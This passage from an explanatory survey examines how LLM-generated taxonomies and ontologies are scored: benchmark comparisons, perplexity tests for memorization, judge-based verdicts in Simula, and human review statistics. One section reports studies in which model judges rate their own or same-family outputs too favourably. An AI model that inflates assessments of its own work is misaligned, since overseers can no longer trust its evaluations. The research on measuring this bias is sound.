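| Lahiri and colleagues, journal surveys | A title and cited papers | Noun phrases in the expert taxonomy | Recall of 18.7% |
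| LLMs4OL 2025, OBI | All the concepts | Direct links | F1 of 39.7% |
| *OntoLearner*, embedding search | All the concepts | Correct parents among 15 candidates | Recall of 9% to 37% |
| *OntoLearner*, Gene Ontology sample | 260 prepared pairs | Correct judgments of is-a links | F1 of 78.4% |

The two Wikipedia rows describe the same model output, scored with different rules for matching names. The score is almost ten times higher under the more tolerant rule.

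The references also differ. An ontology with many levels between "goats" and "Saanen" has more direct links to recover than one that puts the breed directly under the root. Some references allow several parents for a node, and some include links other than is-a. Researchers can also average scores over links, which gives large ontologies more weight, or over ontologies, which weights them equally.

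The scores of two systems can therefore be compared only if they come from the same test, with the same version of the reference, the same candidates and the same matching rule. Most of these results also come from small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Scores for hierarchies also leave out much of what makes an ontology useful. *OntoLearner* describes an evaluation of NeOn-GPT, a method that uses a series of prompts to have GPT-3.5 write an ontology. Compared with an expert ontology of wine, the output had a plausible structure but problems with logical consistency. A generated ontology that matched all the experts' is-a links would get a perfect score if only links were counted, even if it lacked a rule that no wine is both red and white.

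### When the model has already read the reference

Most expert references are public, so a model may have seen them in training. It can then reproduce part of the reference from memory, which raises its score without showing that it could organize an unfamiliar subject. This matters if the score is supposed to predict how well the model will handle a subject with no published taxonomy, but not if the user only wants a copy of the published structure.

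Memorization can also lower a score. If specialists have renamed or moved a concept since the model was trained, a model that reproduces the old version will produce a hierarchy that differs from the current reference. Memorization probably affects exact matching most, because memorized names have the same wording as the reference unless those names have since changed.

Lo and colleagues could not rule out memorization, because Mistral 7B's training data are not public. They argue that the output differed too much from Wikipedia's categories to have been reproduced from memory. The low exact link scores support this, but a model could still benefit from having memorized which topics belong together.

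Lahiri and colleagues chose a single journal partly to reduce the risk that models had seen the taxonomies, but all the journal articles they used were free to read or had free copies online. Their title-only test gives better evidence against memorization. A model that had memorized the surveys should reproduce many of the headings from the title, but Tülu recovered only 13.7% of the noun phrases. They did not report the same test for GPT-4o-mini, which makes the final corrections in TaxoAlign.

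*OntoLearner* looks for signs of memory by measuring perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Very low values suggest that the model was trained on the text or something close to it.

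The test used 1,191 relations from three ontologies and several Qwen models:

| Ontology | Subject | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OM | Units of measure | 129 to 252 |
| QUDT | Quantities and units | 178 to 1,134 |
| GoodRelations | Products and prices | Above 6,148 |

Depending on the model, 29% to 61% of the relations in OM had a perplexity below 100, which *OntoLearner* treats as strong evidence that the models had seen OM in training. The paper found no such sign for GoodRelations, yet two of the larger Qwen models scored 71.8% and 82.7% when assigning its terms to classes. The paper concludes that a model can do well on a published ontology without having memorized it.

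The conclusion is plausible, but perplexity tests it only indirectly. Many textbooks and web pages state that a meter is a unit of length, so a relation from OM may be easy to predict even for a model that was never trained on the ontology. A model may also have been trained on GoodRelations in its original file format and still assign high perplexity to the same relations when they are worded differently.

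Researchers can test for memorization more directly by scoring the model separately on concepts that specialists added to the reference before and after the model's training data were collected. If the score is much lower on the newer concepts, memorization probably explains part of the difference. The two groups need to be similar in depth and subject, because recent additions are often narrower and harder to place.

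## Judging what the reference does not contain

Comparing a generated hierarchy with an expert reference always leaves some unmatched items. Suppose a goat registry that sorts breeds by their main use has no match for these three nodes:

- "Lake Thun Longhair", which does not exist
- a rare dairy breed that the registry has never recorded
- "Swiss goats", a category for people who sort goats by origin

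Precision counts all three as errors, although only the first is false. "Swiss goats" comes from another legitimate way of dividing the subject.

A score can mostly reflect differences in how people divide a subject. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared the chain of categories above each paper in a generated taxonomy with the chain in the experts' version. They then kept the experts' category names but randomly shuffled the papers among them. The shuffled version scored 77.3%, about 35 percentage points more than the models, even after an adjustment for the models' shallower trees. The score therefore mainly penalized models for naming categories differently, which is not necessarily a mistake.

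### Four verdicts for each node

Davidson and colleagues tried to separate good additions from bad ones when they tested Simula with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model judge receives the generated taxonomy and an expert one, and gives every node in both of them one of four verdicts:

- **Good and overlapping:** the node is well defined, relevant to its parent and in a suitable place, and the other taxonomy has an equivalent.
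- **Good and exclusive:** the node meets the same standard, but the other taxonomy has no equivalent.
- **Redundant:** the node duplicates another in its own taxonomy.
- **Bad:** the node is irrelevant, poorly defined or misplaced.

Four scores follow from the counts:

completeness = good and overlapping expert nodes ÷ good expert nodes

soundness = good generated nodes ÷ all generated nodes

novelty = good and exclusive generated nodes ÷ good expert nodes

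coverage = good generated nodes ÷ good expert nodes

Suppose the experts list 10 good breeds and the model lists 15 nodes. Of those nodes, 7 are good and overlapping, 5 are good and exclusive, 1 is redundant and 2 are bad. If each overlapping node matches a different expert breed, completeness is 0.70, soundness is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80, novelty is 0.50 and coverage is 1.20. Ordinary precision would be 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47.

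The judge also grades the experts' nodes, and any it rejects drop out of the denominators. If it wrongly rejected one of the three breeds the model missed, completeness would rise from 0.70 to 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78, even though the model's output had not changed.

The test used three grounded taxonomies (animal phyla and classes, chemical elements, and Dana's classification of minerals) and three conceptual ones. Novelty and coverage apply only to the conceptual ones. Each cell gives Simula's score, then the score for a single prompt.

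| Expert taxonomy | Completeness | Soundness | Novelty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal classes | 0.458, 0.349 | 0.926, 0.918 | | |
| Chemical elements | 0.993, 0.775 | 0.987, 0.864 | | |
| Minerals | 0.762, 0.442 | 0.340, 0.329 | | |
| Online harmful content | 0.749, 0.588 | 0.980, 0.957 | 0.865, 0.412 | 1.614, 1.000 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.726, 0.458 | 0.919, 0.966 | 1.679, 0.193 | 2.405, 0.651 |
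| Risks of language models | 0.867, 0.467 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.267, 0.367 | 1.134, 0.834 |

Simula was more complete than the single prompt on all six subjects, but its soundness was much higher only for the chemical elements. For the conceptual taxonomies, average soundness was 0.97 with either method.

### When novelty and completeness add up to coverage

Davidson and colleagues state that coverage equals completeness plus novelty. Written out, the two sides are:

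coverage = (overlapping generated nodes + exclusive generated nodes) ÷ good expert nodes

completeness + novelty = (overlapping expert nodes + exclusive generated nodes) ÷ good expert nodes

Coverage and the sum are equal only if both taxonomies have the same number of overlapping nodes, which is the case when the nodes correspond one to one. Suppose the experts have one node, "fiber goats", and the judge treats both "mohair goats" and "cashmere goats" as equivalent to it. This adds one overlapping node to the experts' count and two to the model's. With 10 good expert nodes, coverage is then 0.1 higher than the sum.

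If equivalence were exact, two nodes equivalent to the same third node would be equivalent to each other, and the judge would mark one as redundant. A model's similarity judgments may not be that consistent, so the judge may mark neither.

Every published coverage figure equals the sum of the completeness and novelty scores to three decimal places. For the risks of language models, those scores appear to be 26 ÷ 30 for completeness and 8 ÷ 30 for novelty. The fractions add up to 1.133, but the published figure is 1.134, which is the sum of the rounded scores. Davidson and colleagues therefore probably added the two scores instead of counting the good nodes directly, so the figures cannot show whether the nodes corresponded one to one.

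### Soundness of 0.34 for minerals and 0.97 for conceptual topics

The judge rejected about two thirds of Simula's mineral nodes. The score does not separate bad nodes from redundant ones, so the rejected nodes could be invented minerals, duplicates or real minerals in the wrong place. Dana's system sorts minerals by both composition and crystal structure, and a model that sorted them by composition alone would misplace many real ones by that standard. If the overlapping nodes correspond one to one, Simula's mineral taxonomy also had at least 0.762 ÷ 0.340 = 2.2 times as many nodes as the experts' had good ones.

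Animals and elements scored 0.93 and 0.99, so the results don't show that models are unsound on grounded subjects in general. But the 0.97 for conceptual topics is hard to interpret because so little could count as a mistake there. "Mocking regional accents", placed under "hate and harassment", is well defined and relevant, and so is "mocking regional accents in work meetings". The second looks like attribute inflation, yet nothing in the definition of a good node clearly excludes it. The 0.97 is reasonable evidence that the nodes were on topic and seldom repeated each other, but weaker evidence that a specialist would want them all.

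The judge may also have been too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

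The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a judge accepts a share c of valid nodes and a share a of invalid ones, then:

reported soundness = c × true soundness + a × (1 − true soundness)

true soundness = (reported soundness − a) ÷ (c − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating c and a from a sample that people have labeled. In its example, with c = 0.9 and a = 0.3, the judge overestimates any true score below 0.75 and underestimates any above it. For a reported soundness of 0.97 and a judge that accepts every valid node, the formula gives:

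| Invalid nodes accepted | True soundness |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.70 |

Leniency like that found by Jain and colleagues would therefore lower the 0.97 only to about 0.88. The true value could be much lower only if the judge accepted nearly everything, but it rejected most of the mineral nodes. The standard for conceptual nodes seems a bigger problem than the judge's general leniency, though code feedback is an imperfect guide to how a model judges taxonomies.

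One useful control is to plant faulty nodes and count how many the judge rejects. Another is to report how the judge rates the experts' own taxonomy, as *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* does in its tests on software engineering. On a scale of 1 to 5, three model judges on average rated TnT-LLM's taxonomies 0.018 points above the experts' and CLIMB's 0.969 points below. These judges could evidently distinguish a weaker method from a stronger one, even though they were also three of the five models that generated the taxonomies.

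A high rate of faults can mislead if the expert taxonomies are not checked for the same faults. In *TaxoBench*, GPT-4o found siblings that overlapped in meaning in 75.9% of the generated taxonomies, but 80.6% of the experts' taxonomies also had them under an embedding-based version of the same criterion. This fault therefore does not distinguish generated taxonomies from expert ones.

### A judge from the generator's own family

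Simula's generator and judge were both Gemini models. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge evidence that models prefer model-generated text, but reply that they asked the judge only whether nodes were equivalent to others or appropriate in context, not for a preference. They suggest repeating the test with separate models.

Later evidence weakens that reply. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether outputs met particular requirements. In two of their tests a program could check the answers. They calculated:

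self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, 10 of the 12 models had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares two small error rates. When the task was to follow simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 models had a ratio above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. Models also showed a bias toward others in the same family.

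Hiding the author's name does little to prevent this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. The bias also varies between models. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

It is unclear how much this affected Simula's scores. Pombal and colleagues did not test Gemini, but Google's related open model Gemma 3 27B had ratios of only 1.03 and 1.08 in the two tests. The comparison between Simula and the single prompt is fairly safe because Gemini wrote both taxonomies, but the comparison with the experts is less safe. Simula's average coverage of 1.72 on conceptual topics implies that it produced 72% more good nodes than the experts did, which holds only if the judge applied the same standard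 to Gemini's nodes as to theirs.

A related model may also share the generator's false beliefs, which even an impartial judge would then accept.

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 count as about 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04 independent votes.

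Juries of different models do better. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction test, a majority vote of five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of 14 models still rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the jury rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

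### How closely model judges agree with people

Tests on taxonomies give quite different answers about how far model judges agree with people:

| Study | What the judge rated | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *TaxoBench* | Similarity of 190 generated trees to expert ones | 0.89 |
| *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* | 11 taxonomies on 12 criteria | −0.15 to 0.71, depending on the judge |
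| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | Consistency, completeness and independence of categories | 0.45 to 0.52 |

All three studies use measures on which 1 is perfect agreement, but the measures differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

The high figure from *TaxoBench* is for GPT-4o on the most constrained task. GPT-4o and the specialists used the same rubric to compare each tree with an expert version. The result shows that GPT-4o can recognize resemblance to a reference, which is different from deciding whether an unmatched node is valid.

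In the software engineering study, the two human evaluators agreed with each other at 0.59. Against these evaluators, GPT-5.2 scored 0.52 and 0.53, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.54 and 0.67, and Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.68 and 0.71. Mistral Large 3 scored below 0.2, and Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below zero. The three better models were also fairly close to the human level on seven other datasets, where human agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A strong model can therefore replace a second human rater here, but a single rater's judgment is only moderately reliable.

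*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the steps in models' reasoning into categories. Model and human judges disagreed mostly on ambiguous categories, and their agreement rose to 0.80 on well-defined ones. This suggests that model judges are least reliable on conceptual topics, where unmatched nodes most need to be judged.

Another way to assess a classification that differs from the experts' is to test whether people can use it. If independent annotators put the same items in the same categories, the categories are at least clear. The software engineering study ran this test with three models as annotators. At the lowest level, agreement was 0.60 for the taxonomies GPT-5.2 built with TnT-LLM and 0.59 for the experts' own. For a set of discussions about quantum software, where TnT-LLM produced more than three times as many nodes as the experts, agreement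 fell from 0.47 at the top level to 0.37 at the fourth. Clear categories can still contain false claims, so this test complements fact-checking.

### Expert review

Specialists can settle many cases that a model judge cannot, provided that the questions are specific. A reviewer of unmatched goat nodes might answer these:

1. Does the thing exist, and which source confirms it?
2. Is everything it covers also covered by its parent?
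3. Does the registry already contain it under another name?
4. If it is missing, is that a gap in the registry or the result of another way of sorting goats?
5. Is it too narrow or too broad for the taxonomy's purpose?

Each question needs "can't tell" as an option, and each answer leads to a different action. An invented breed should be deleted, a misplaced one should be moved, and a missed synonym should be merged. "Swiss goats" might belong in a separate branch for origin.

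At least two people should review each node without seeing each other's answers. A good example is *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining scientific hypotheses, in which two annotators worked from the same instructions as the model judge but could not see its verdicts or each other's. An error counted only if both flagged it, a cautious rule that excludes real errors noticed by only one annotator.

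The simplest measure of agreement is the share of nodes on which reviewers give the same verdict, but some of that happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers check 100 nodes. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%. Since each accepts 70% of the nodes, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ is 0.22 ÷ 0.42 = 0.52.

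Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every node is valid. If two reviewers judge 100 nodes, both accept 90, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts, they agree on 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so κ is slightly negative. Gwet's AC2, which the software engineering study used, is less sensitive to this imbalance. Krippendorff's alpha, used in *Tiny Moves*, extends to more than two reviewers. It is best to publish the counts as well, since two reviewers who accept nearly everything may not agree on what makes a node bad.

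Specialists also overlook errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, and gave it passages from the papers. They classified the faults in 68 answers, then tested the classification with 10 other scientists, who each wrote 12 questions. The final schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures.

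In a two-hour session, each of the 10 scientists first commented freely on the answers and then went through a list of 34 questions based on the schema:

| Error | Noticed without the list | Noticed with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |

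The scientists readily spotted mistakes about their research but seldom checked references. With the list, eight found fabricated citations, though the paper's text names only five of them. Reviewers of a taxonomy may similarly question "Angora" under "dairy goats" but accept an invented identifier beside "Saanen". Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest leaving some of these checks to software, which would let reviewers concentrate on meaning.

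The list always came second, so some of the extra errors may have turned up because the scientists looked again. They also found 34 questions tiring, and they disagreed about what makes a good answer. Some wanted full technical detail that others called verbose. Reviewers of a taxonomy could similarly disagree about how far to divide "dairy goats", which is a reason to tell them the taxonomy's purpose before they start. The study covered only scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, and it did not test taxonomies.

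### Estimating precision from a sample

Reviewing every unmatched node is often too expensive, but a random sample gives a usable estimate. Suppose a hierarchy has 1,000 nodes and 600 match the reference. Specialists check 100 of the 400 unmatched nodes, chosen at random, and find 70 valid. Then:

estimated precision = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88

Treating every unmatched node as false would give 0.60. The margin of error (at 95% confidence) comes only from the sampled part:

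margin = 1.96 × 0.40 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.036

The estimate is therefore 0.88, give or take about 0.04. If the sample had 25 nodes and the same share were valid, the margin would be about 0.07.

The calculation assumes that all 600 matched nodes are valid, which a lookup does not guarantee. Also checking 100 of the matched nodes would test this. If 95 were valid, the estimate would fall to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.85, again plus or minus about 0.04.

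Undecided cases should be reported separately. Suppose 150 nodes match the reference, and reviewers judge 70 of the other 100 valid and 20 invalid but cannot decide on 10. Precision is then 0.88 if all 10 are invalid and 0.92 if all are valid. It also makes sense to sample each level of the taxonomy separately and weight the results by the number of nodes at that level, because errors may become more common with depth.

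A model judge could label all 400 unmatched nodes, with the specialists' sample used to correct for its errors. Suppose the judge accepts 89.4% of the 400, and the sample shows that it accepts 96% of valid nodes and 74% of invalid ones. The earlier formula then gives a valid share of (0.894 − 0.74) ÷ (0.96 − 0.74) = 0.70, which matches the specialists' finding. But dividing by 0.22 multiplies any error in the judge's acceptance rate by about 4.5, and the 74% is estimated from only 30 invalid nodes. A judge this lenient adds almost nothing to the specialists' 100 verdicts.
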